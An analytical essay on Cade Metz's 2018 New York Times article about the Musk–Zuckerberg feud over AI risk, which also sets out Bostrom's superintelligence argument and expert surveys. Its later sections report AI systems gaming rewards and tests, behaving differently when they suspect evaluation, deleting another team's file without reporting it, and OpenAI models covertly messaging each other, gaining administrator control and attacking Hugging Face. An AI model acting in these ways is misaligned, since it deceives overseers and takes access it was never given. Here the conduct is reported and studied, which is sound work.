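# "Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots": Cade Metz's 2018 New York Times article on AI danger

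## What did the article report, and how did it know?

*Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), by Cade Metz, is a New York Times article about the possible dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and two technology executives who disagreed about them. The Times published it online on 9 June 2018 and printed a version the next day on page BU1, the front of its Sunday business section, under the headline "Moguls and Killer Robots". Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX and the electric-car maker Tesla, had warned since 2014 that machines smarter than people could turn on them. Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), called such talk irresponsible. Metz made their quarrel the center of a wider report on how Silicon Valley had come to argue about AI.

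Metz covered AI, robotics and driverless cars for the Times. He had previously been a senior staff writer at Wired and the US editor of The Register, a British technology news site, according to his biography on the Weights & Biases podcast page *Cade Metz — The Stories Behind the Rise of AI*. His colleague Jack Nicas contributed reporting from Palm Springs, California.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, as quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*. Metz described it more loosely, as machines that go beyond narrow tasks such as driving and "can actually outthink humans". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's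 future. Metz used the phrase once, without explaining it, to describe what a think tank worked on. AI safety is research on making AI systems do what people intend and not cause serious harm. Metz put that term in quotation marks, as the name of research groups at the AI laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI.

### The dinner

On 2 August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*, on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The fear, as Metz summarized it, was that if people created machines smarter than themselves, the machines could turn against them. In Metz's paraphrase, Musk's request to the rest of the industry was fairly modest. He wanted companies to consider the unintended consequences of what they were building before they released it.

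Zuckerberg thought Musk was being an alarmist, and on 19 November 2014 he had Musk to dinner at his house in Palo Alto. Two researchers from Facebook's new AI lab and two other Facebook executives joined them. They tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong, but failed. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk said, according to Yann LeCun, the researcher who led the lab.

The dinner, which nobody had reported before, is the article's main piece of news, but the evidence for it is thin. LeCun is the only guest Metz named as a source, and Metz attributed only that one quotation to him. Metz gave no source for the date, the guest list or the attempt at persuasion. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would "talk in detail" about the evening, so one of them may have confirmed that it took place. LeCun worked for Zuckerberg in 2018 and had been one of the people trying to change Musk's mind. LeCun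 and Musk were no friendlier later on; SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and Meta's AI maestro Yann LeCun almost come to blows* (2024) describes them arguing on X over a holiday weekend about Musk's company xAI. LeCun was still at Meta in November 2025, when *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025) reported that he planned to leave and start his own company.

That is a reason to treat the line with care, but hardly a reason to disbelieve it. The line reflects somewhat well on Musk, it comes from a man who disagreed with him, and it matches what Musk was saying publicly in the same months. The bigger weakness is that the article includes little of what was said that evening. Five people from Facebook argued with Musk over dinner, and the article gives none of their arguments.

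No second guest has clearly filled the gap. Metz wrote about the same people again in *Genius Makers*, his 2021 book on the rivalry among Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. The publisher's description of the book mentions neither the dinner nor a new witness. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) doesn't mention the dinner either, at least in the version that ran in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, although the reporters had spoken to more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs.

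In the 2023 account, Musk's opponent is Larry Page rather than Zuckerberg. In July 2015, at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley, Musk argued late into the night with Page, then the chief executive of Google. Page looked forward to people merging with intelligent machines and to many kinds of intelligence competing until the best won. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life, and the two stopped speaking soon afterwards. Fortune (2023) quotes Musk telling the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because Page, in his view, was not taking AI safety seriously enough.

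Zuckerberg does appear in the 2023 story, in a part that would have been useful to readers in 2018. When DeepMind's founders were looking for a buyer, they insisted that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any machine that could do whatever a brain can. Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did but would not accept the conditions, and DeepMind went to Google. So the disagreement at dinner had a commercial history. Musk's most consequential quarrel over AI was probably with someone the 2018 article does not name.

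### Two days in July 2017

The public half of the dispute is much better documented. In July 2017 Musk spoke to the National Governors Association in Rhode Island and complained that policymakers and technology leaders were not worried enough. Cosmic Log's *Zuck and Musk trade zingers over AI fears* quotes him as saying that he kept sounding the alarm, but "until people see robots going down the street, killing people" they would not know how to react, because the danger seemed "so ethereal". Metz left the speech out, and his article gives no particular cause for Zuckerberg's irritation nearly three years after the dinner.

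Zuckerberg showed his irritation on Sunday 23 July, in a live Facebook video streamed from his backyard during a barbecue. He said that he was "really optimistic", that he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that he found their attitude "pretty irresponsible". His reason, as Metz summarised it, was that panic so early could threaten the benefits of self-driving cars and of AI in health care. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* (2017) reports the medical argument in a sharper form. Zuckerberg said that anyone who argues against AI is arguing against better diagnosis for the sick, and that he could not see how people did that "in good conscience".

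This argument has force against anyone who wants to stop or seriously slow the work. Whether it applies to Musk depends on what he was asking for. Big Think reported that, on a conference panel in January 2017, he accepted that government regulation would be needed, though he disliked the thought that it would be a "bit of a buzzkill". Regulation can delay a medical product, so Zuckerberg had some reason to worry. But he was weighing benefits that he expected soon against a harm that Musk expected from much more capable machines, and neither man said in public how he would trade one off against the other.

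BusinessWorld's *Tech billionaires Musk, Zuckerberg trade barbs over artificial intelligence* reported that Musk replied on Tuesday 25 July, two days after the video. "I've talked to Mark about this," he wrote on Twitter. "His understanding of the subject is limited." The same day, Zuckerberg praised AI in another post and mentioned that a Facebook paper had just won an award at a leading computer vision conference, which Fortune (2017) interpreted as a response to Musk's word "limited".

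When Musk said in 2017, "I've talked to Mark about this," readers had only his word for it. From Metz's 2018 account of the dinner, they learned of at least one such talk, quite likely the one Musk had in mind. Still, the only direct dealings between the two men that Metz described were one dinner, one video and one tweet.

### The imperfect messenger

Metz gave one part of the article the heading "The Imperfect Messenger". Few of the people who warned about AI had Musk's technical credibility, he wrote, few if any had spent as much time and money on the subject, and perhaps none had "as complicated a history with the technology". In 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that studies existential risks. The same year he helped to found OpenAI. In 2017 he unveiled Neuralink, a start-up with $100 million behind it that aimed to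 connect brains to computers. And only a few weeks after telling Zuckerberg's guests that AI was dangerous, he telephoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving car. (Metz gave no source for the call. Two people were on the line, and one of them was already his witness for the dinner.)

Metz then pointed to two fatal crashes of Teslas with the company's autonomous technology, in May 2016 and March 2018. He also described a recent earnings call on which Musk scolded journalists for neglecting the deaths such technology could prevent. Metz found this "a remarkable stance" for someone who calls AI a danger to humanity.

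It is less remarkable than he made it sound. A person can believe that software that steers a car will save lives and also that a machine far cleverer than any human might be impossible to control. These beliefs contradict each other only if "A.I." means a single thing. The earnings call does show Musk using Zuckerberg's own argument, that alarm about a technology leads to deaths, when his company's product was under attack.

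Metz left out stronger evidence for the charge that Musk was inconsistent. Musk had invested in DeepMind, according to Metz and colleagues, to be closer to the creation of the technology he feared. In late 2017 he tried to take control of OpenAI, turn it into a commercial operation and join it to Tesla. The other founders resisted, and in February 2018, four months before the article came out, he told the staff he was leaving. The article gave no indication that he had left.

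Metz's description of OpenAI also differs from the lab's founding statement. He wrote that Musk had helped to create the lab with the "explicit goal" of creating superintelligence with safeguards to keep it from getting out of control, and that this "clearly aligned him with Mr. Bostrom". The founding statement of 11 December 2015, which Conn (2015) reprinted in *OpenAI Announced*, gives a different goal, to "advance digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, free of any need to make money. It does not use the word superintelligence. The most advanced system it mentions is "human-level AI", meaning human performance on virtually every intellectual task, which is well below Bostrom's threshold for superintelligence. The founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much such a system could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", but they described no safeguards. The closest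 they came was to hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the sentence from OpenAI's website, including the word "safely", the day after the announcement. In the copy that OpenAI (2015) keeps on its site under the original date, the sentence ends at "possible", without "safely". The mission in OpenAI's first tax filing, for 2016, which the programmer Willison extracted, again begins with advancing digital intelligence. Metz may well have captured what some of the founders privately hoped and feared, as Musk's later remarks about Page suggest, but "explicit" is still the wrong word for it.

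### What happened at Asilomar

Metz described a January 2017 gathering of AI researchers, philosophers, economists and lawyers, which the Future of Life Institute held at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. On the second day, a nine-person panel discussed superintelligence. Someone asked each panellist whether superintelligence was possible, and each said yes until the microphone reached Musk. He said "No", and the room laughed because everyone knew he believed it was.

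Other sources confirm most of this. The schedule in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists a panel of nine on Saturday 7 January, the second full day. Musk and Bostrom sat with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, the writer Sam Harris, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Pepping (2017), in *AI Superintelligence*, confirms that the discussion opened with about three minutes of quick questions, which the panellists could answer with yes, no or "it's complicated".

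The accounts differ on which question Musk was answering. In Marketing AI Institute's summary of the video, all nine agree that superintelligence is possible, and Musk's joke comes at the next question, "Will it actually happen?" Bostrom, whose book had started much of the discussion, answered that second question with only "probably". If this version is right, Metz merged two questions that should be kept separate, since something can be possible and never happen. He also left out the hedge from Bostrom, whose influence, Metz wrote, some would call fear-mongering.

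Metz's next quotation loses more context by being so short. He quotes Musk as saying, "We are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending," which sounds like a prophecy of doom in the article. In Big Think's report of the panel, the remark leads into a practical question about what kind of world with digital superintelligence people would want to live in. Harris had said something similar, that only a catastrophe or some other world-changing event would prevent superintelligence from arriving, and Musk seems to have meant much the same.

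Musk's answer to the practical question was that people would need a fast direct link between brain and computer, and that AI would have to be open to anyone who wanted it, since a small group with sole control of it could become "dictators". Metz kept the brain link, which led into Neuralink, but left out wide access. Wide access was Musk's proposal for making AI less dangerous, and it was the idea he shared with OpenAI's founding statement. Without it, an implant appears to be his only remedy. The panel may not have been the best source for anyone's considered view, though. Chalmers lists it among his *conversations, debates, and panels* with the comment that, despite the cast, "it didn't really work".

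Metz introduced the scene with an earlier meeting at the same place, where, he wrote, geneticists gathered in 1975 to discuss whether their work, "gene editing", would end up harming the world. They were discussing recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. "Gene editing" usually means a later, more precise technique that alters chosen points in an organism's own genome. Metz had used the broader and correct term, "genetic engineering", when he covered the AI conference for Wired in February 2017, so the error first appeared in the Times article.

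The wrong term does little harm by itself, but the article also omits the outcome of the 1975 meeting, which matters more to the comparison. According to Rogers, who covered the meeting as a journalist and recalled it in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, 140 researchers spent four days drafting safety guidelines for their own experiments. Metz also left out the list of 23 principles for AI research that the 2017 conference produced, though he included the joke from the panel.

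The Times does not appear to have corrected any of these points. Brown University's computer science department hosts a copy of the article, but it was printed on 10 June 2018, the day after publication, so it would not show a later correction.

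## How much of the argument about superintelligence reached the reader?

In one sentence, Metz summarized Musk's fear that machines smarter than people could turn against them. He then pointed readers to three films, *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but did not explain why a machine would turn on anyone. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book Musk had recommended, is largely an attempt to explain this.

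The conclusion of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is more guarded than its reputation suggests. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, sets out the reasoning as a formal outline. Its main thesis is that existential catastrophe is a plausible "default" outcome of a rapid rise to superintelligence, meaning that it could well happen unless people act to prevent it. Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, though humans have the advantage of making the first move.

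### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom begins with his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake). *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which does not determine which ends to pursue.

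An old objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and then do it. Bostrom is willing to grant that moral facts exist, and even that they motivate anyone who fully understands them. But a machine might be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed for that understanding. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

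The reply seems right, but it only establishes which minds are possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis on much the same ground, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Neither argument shows which minds companies will build. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, and an optimist can argue that they absorb human values from it. Bostrom considered machines that inherit human motives, but he meant copies of human brains, and he warned that the copying could easily corrupt the motives.

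Even a goal that sounds harmless, such as counting sand, could be dangerous because of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Bostrom lists five of these means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. A machine that calculates pi can find more digits with more computers, and none if someone switches it off. People could threaten such a machine, and their bodies and surroundings contain material it could use. If it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, it would stop cooperating, even if it hated no one.

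Giving the machine a modest goal may not prevent this. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to recount them, because every check makes success slightly more certain. This works only if the machine maximizes its expected success and has nothing better to do with the resources. The argument doesn't apply to a machine that stops at 99% certainty, and it is not obvious that today's systems maximize anything so single-mindedly. Bostrom also accepts that an agent with powerful rivals, or without cheap technology, may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources, so instrumental convergence is most worrying in a machine that is far ahead of everyone else.

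It is hard to write down a good goal for the machine, though giving it one is the natural answer. In the book passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI's final goal is to "make the project's sponsor happy". At first it gives helpful answers and earns money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would work better.

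Critics find this silly, since a machine that can do brain surgery can surely work out that the sponsor did not mean that. Bostrom replies that the machine may understand this and still act on the goal its designers specified rather than the one they had in mind. A better objection is that designers no longer have to write a goal in a sentence, because they can train a system on examples and human judgments. But the system then learns to produce whatever the judges approve of, including what they approve by mistake.

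*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives some mathematical support for this worry. It examines pairs of scoring rules, one for what people really want and one that stands in for it. The pair is "unhackable" if raising the stand-in score can never lower the real one. When a system may choose among all possible ways of acting, including ones that involve chance, a pair is unhackable only if one of the rules gives every outcome the same score, which makes that rule useless. When the system has a limited set of behaviors, useful unhackable pairs always exist. The result is therefore a reason for caution about open-ended systems, but it does not rule out safe scores for narrow tasks.

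Developers could also test a machine before they release it. Bostrom replies that a machine with bad goals, if it understood its situation, would behave well while it was weak in order to be released, then act on its real goals once nobody could stop it. He calls this the treacherous turn. He imagines years in which smarter cars crash less and smarter weapons hit fewer bystanders, until everyone reasonably concludes that smarter machines are safer. The turn can also happen without deception, as when the machine built to make its sponsor happy behaves well until it thinks of the electrodes.

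A weakness of this part of the argument is that if safe and unsafe machines both behave well in tests, no test result can reassure anyone, and the same suspicion could apply to machines that already exist. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whom Metz quoted, made a similar complaint. A defender can reply that the theory predicts a system will behave differently when it has reason to think it is being watched. In a small test that peralice (2026) called very tentative in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behavior. That difference fits the prediction, but it is a long way from a plan to seize power.

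The last step is that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Should we be afraid of AI?*, a skeptical essay by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, quotes him. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better one, which could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom thinks the first project to go through this could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world completely.

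Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned this in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. He pointed out that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times as productive, it would be worth a trillion dollars, still less than the world's armed forces. If it became 10,000 times as productive, it would still have only a modest share of world output, and governments could confiscate its property. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and unexpected jump could give one project a decisive lead, but without such a jump he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

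Another commenter had argued that a project would not have to outproduce the world, since it could steal, or concentrate on a small target such as the armies. Christiano replied that stealing works only if the project is better at it than everyone else, and he thought AI looked more suited to productive work than to war. In a much later comment, Daniel Kokotajlo defended a comparison with the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. A few hundred men won with the help of local rebels, and a machine could similarly advise one side in a human war. The conquests show that a small force can sometimes win, but not that it usually would, and much still depends on speed.

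### What Metz kept

Very little of this is in the article.

| Step in the argument | What the article has |
|---|---|
| High intelligence can go with almost any goal | Nothing |
| Different goals lead to the same means | Nothing |
| It is hard to write down what people want | A hint, in the story of a boat race |
| Good behavior may last only while a machine is weak | Nothing |
| The first superintelligence may gain a decisive lead | A hint, in Sam Harris's warning that an arms race may leave too little time for safety |

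Metz stated the conclusion and left out nearly all the reasons for it. He named Bostrom, called the book's effect on the discussion "outsized", and added the remark about fear-mongering. A reader could learn that Bostrom was influential and controversial, but not what he had argued.

A newspaper article about two businessmen has no room for a five-step argument and the objections to it, but it did have room for one more sentence explaining that a machine could harm people without malice if they stood in the way of its goal. Without that sentence, "turn against us" suggests that the machine changes its loyalties. In Bostrom's argument, the machine's goal can stay the same while its abilities grow. Bostrom is partly to blame for the confusion, because "treacherous turn" also sounds like a betrayal. Of the three films, *2001* comes closest to his idea, since its computer kills astronauts who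 plan to disconnect it.

### The boat race

The article's one technical example could have supplied the missing reason. Metz wrote that OpenAI taught a system to play a boat-racing video game and encouraged it to score as high as possible. The system won points while spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats. Metz called this "the kind of unpredictability" that raises grave concerns about AI.

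OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, explains what had happened. The game, CoastRunners, awards points for hitting targets along the route and gives no direct reward for progress around the course. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to repeat those that raise its score. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race, but the program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

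Suppose, for example, that each target is worth 100 points, and that a boat which races properly hits 30 targets and finishes in two minutes, scoring 3,000. If a boat in the lagoon hits three targets every ten seconds, it hits 36 in the same two minutes and scores 3,600, which is 20% more, without ever finishing the race.

A bonus for finishing may not stop the boat from circling. If the game lasts two minutes, any bonus above 600 points makes racing the better choice. But if it lasts five minutes, the boat can circle for three, collect 5,400 points, and then race to the finish for the usual 3,000 and the bonus. Circling first adds the same number of points however large the bonus is (ignoring the time it takes to get in and out of the lagoon).

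DeepMind (2020) describes the mistake more exactly. The points for hitting targets changed the optimal policy, the way of playing that earns the highest total. Extra rewards can do this unless they are "potential-based". Here that roughly means the boat would gain a point for each meter it moved toward the finish and lose a point for each meter it moved back, so a full circle would earn nothing.

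This is a misspecified objective, meaning that a system can score well without doing what its designers wanted. The word "unpredictability" puts the fault in the wrong place. Anyone who had compared the points available in the lagoon with those on the course could have predicted the circling, and a more reliable program would only have circled more consistently. The word does have some basis, since the behavior surprised the researchers and OpenAI itself complained that such behavior breaks the engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable. But Metz mentioned the points without explaining that the researchers had assumed they would reflect racing, or that the boat outscored people. Without those two facts, the boat appears to have malfunctioned rather than succeeded at the wrong task.

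As evidence about superintelligence, the boat example supports only the claim that goals are hard to write down. The AI steering the boat showed no sign of seeking resources or resisting shutdown, and it had no model of what its designers wanted. A mistake in one game also does not show that mistakes will persist when engineers are looking for them. Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies, including learning from human demonstrations and feedback, though they expected these to have faults too.

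### Do current models do the same?

Developers now routinely train language models on human feedback, but the problem, which researchers usually call reward hacking, persists. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints a table from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the independent evaluator METR. With the ordinary prompt, cheating occurred in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%.

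A much larger study, Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), tested how much small changes in a task matter. It included 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating, and an agent could report the fault instead.

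When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before any agent could see a teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that any code that passed the tests they could see would count as accepted. Cheating rose to 30 of 68 among single agents given that sentence and fell to 4 of 68 among team agents without it. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid built the flaw into every task and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so these rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

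Models also differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

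A low rate in one set of tests may not carry over to another. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told an Astra model, probably an earlier version, that the task would measure "your ability to play chess". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, it used the engine in none of five games. Hoang argues that the first wording was ambiguous. That is fair, but Bostrom's example of the sponsor and the electrodes also depends on ambiguous wording.

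The evidence is mixed on whether the problem grows with ability, which is the question that matters most for superintelligence. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel, and compared their scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests of the same features in combination. All the leading agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests and worse on the hidden ones, but the gap was wider for smaller models. Rogero cites other studies in which more capable models generally cheated more often, and argues that models' methods of cheating are becoming more sophisticated.

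In his most serious example, OpenAI models exploited a software management system inside the company for over two months in 2026, first to pass messages to one another and then to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued the training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate, and soon afterwards they got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given. Acquiring unauthorized access to get a better score is close to what Bostrom meant by instrumental convergence.

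## Did AI researchers regard the worry as fringe?

Readers who cannot judge Bostrom's argument themselves may reasonably ask whether the people who build AI take it seriously. Metz answered by describing a debate about the dangers of AI between the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Sam Harris, who had sat on the Asilomar panel. It took place in March 2018 at a private conference that Amazon and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, held in Palm Springs, and the Times obtained a recording.

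Harris warned that the world was in an arms race toward AI, so researchers might not have the time they needed to make superintelligence safe. Brooks replied, "This is something you have made up," and implied that the argument was unscientific because nobody could prove it right or wrong. Harris said he would take this personally "if it actually made sense".

When the moderator asked for questions, Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, walked onto the stage and criticized Harris for three minutes. He said current systems were so limited that it made no sense to spend so much time worrying about superintelligence. He also said the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, not the researchers working on AI. Among AI scientists, he said, the idea that it was time to start worrying was "very much a fringe argument".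 Metz gave no figures for or against this claim, although several were available.

### Can anyone test the argument?

Brooks's complaint has some merit. Harris was comparing how long safety research will take with how long developers will need to build superintelligence, and nobody can measure either in advance. Harris also gave no date by which superintelligence must arrive, so if it has not arrived by 2050, he can still say that it is coming.

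The reassuring view is also hard to test, since Brooks could not run an experiment to show that researchers will have enough time. Parts of the case for concern can be tested. Researchers can check whether AI systems exploit badly chosen scores or take access that nobody gave them, and some systems have done both. Etzioni later made the question of timing easier to test by writing an article that proposed warning signs that general-purpose AI is close. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post about the article, lists these signs, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that can formulate their own learning problems.

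So "made up" seems too strong. The objection works well against anyone who is certain of disaster, but according to Metz, Harris said only that time might run short.

### Etzioni's survey

Etzioni did have some data from a March 2016 survey, which the American Association for AI (AAAI) sent on his behalf to 193 of its fellows. AAAI honors fellows for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the only question, which followed Bostrom's definition of superintelligence: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

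Etzioni published these results as evidence that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that he had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat, and had then argued that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, although he was seriously worried about the risk. They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also pointed out that the same figures would support a headline saying that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

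They were right about the survey, and Etzioni's response of 2 November 2016 did not address their point. He apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stressed that his article offered unique data, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and left the remaining disagreements to be resolved over time.

The two sides disagreed less than the word "fringe" suggests. Inverse quotes Etzioni as calling malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years or more. On the other side, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. He wanted to start early because he thought the research and coordination needed would probably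 take several decades. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how long preparation would take, which Etzioni's survey did not cover.

In the same article, Metz quoted Dafoe on how it had become possible to discuss AI risk without seeming "lost in science fiction", but did not mention that Dafoe had publicly disputed Etzioni's evidence. Dafoe is a political scientist, so he fits Etzioni's description of the people who worry. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, does not fit it, and neither does David McAllester, an AAAI fellow whose work influenced the algorithms of the chess computer Deep Blue. According to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, McAllester thought it inevitable that machines would design smarter versions of themselves.

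### What researchers said about danger

A few examples cannot show what most of a profession thinks. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013 that asked about danger. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

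Of the 549 people asked, 170 replied, and on average they put the chance of existential catastrophe at 18%. But 115 of the 170 had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organized, including one for enthusiasts of general-purpose AI. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors replied, and their average was 8%. Dafoe and Russell relied on this group in their reply to Etzioni, writing that more than half of its respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, which could mean as few as 15 people.

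Müller and Bostrom also recount a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

AI Impacts, a research group, ran much larger surveys by writing to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with one from 2016. The surveys' question about outcomes closely followed Müller and Bostrom's but assumed a more capable machine, one that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The paper also cites a 2019 survey by another team.

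| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, all four groups | 170 | 31% | Mean 18% |
| 2012–13, most-cited authors | 29 | 29% | Mean 8% |
| 2016, conference authors | At least 259 | Above 15% | Median 5% |
| 2019, conference authors | 524 | 20% | Median 2% |
| 2022, conference authors | 738 | 17% | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| 2023, conference and journal authors | 2,778 | 15% | Median 5%, mean 9% |

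The 2016 survey is the best test of Etzioni's claim, because it took place only two years before the debate. The resulting paper was also easy to find, since it was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome and a 20% chance to an extremely good one. 49% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, which is too many for that view to be fringe. However, the survey's examples of safety research included making systems easier to interpret, and someone could want more of that without ever thinking about superintelligence.

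By 2023 the share who wanted safety to have a higher priority had risen to 70%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also showed respondents a summary of Russell's argument that a very capable machine gives people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". 54% called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, and only 14% said it was not real or not important.

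Some results from the same survey still support Etzioni. When AI Impacts asked how valuable it was to work on Russell's problem now, compared with other problems in AI, 31% said more valuable, 30% said less and 39% said about the same. 55% told Grace and colleagues that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. A typical respondent, then, saw a small chance of catastrophe and an important unsolved problem, but did not think the problem was especially urgent or that the public understood it. Etzioni could more easily have defended the claim that few of his colleagues would drop their own work to deal with superintelligence.

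### How far to trust the surveys

The percentages are rough. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents one of three questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% when the question was about AI advances in general, but 10% when it was about people being unable to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap shows how much the wording affected the answers.

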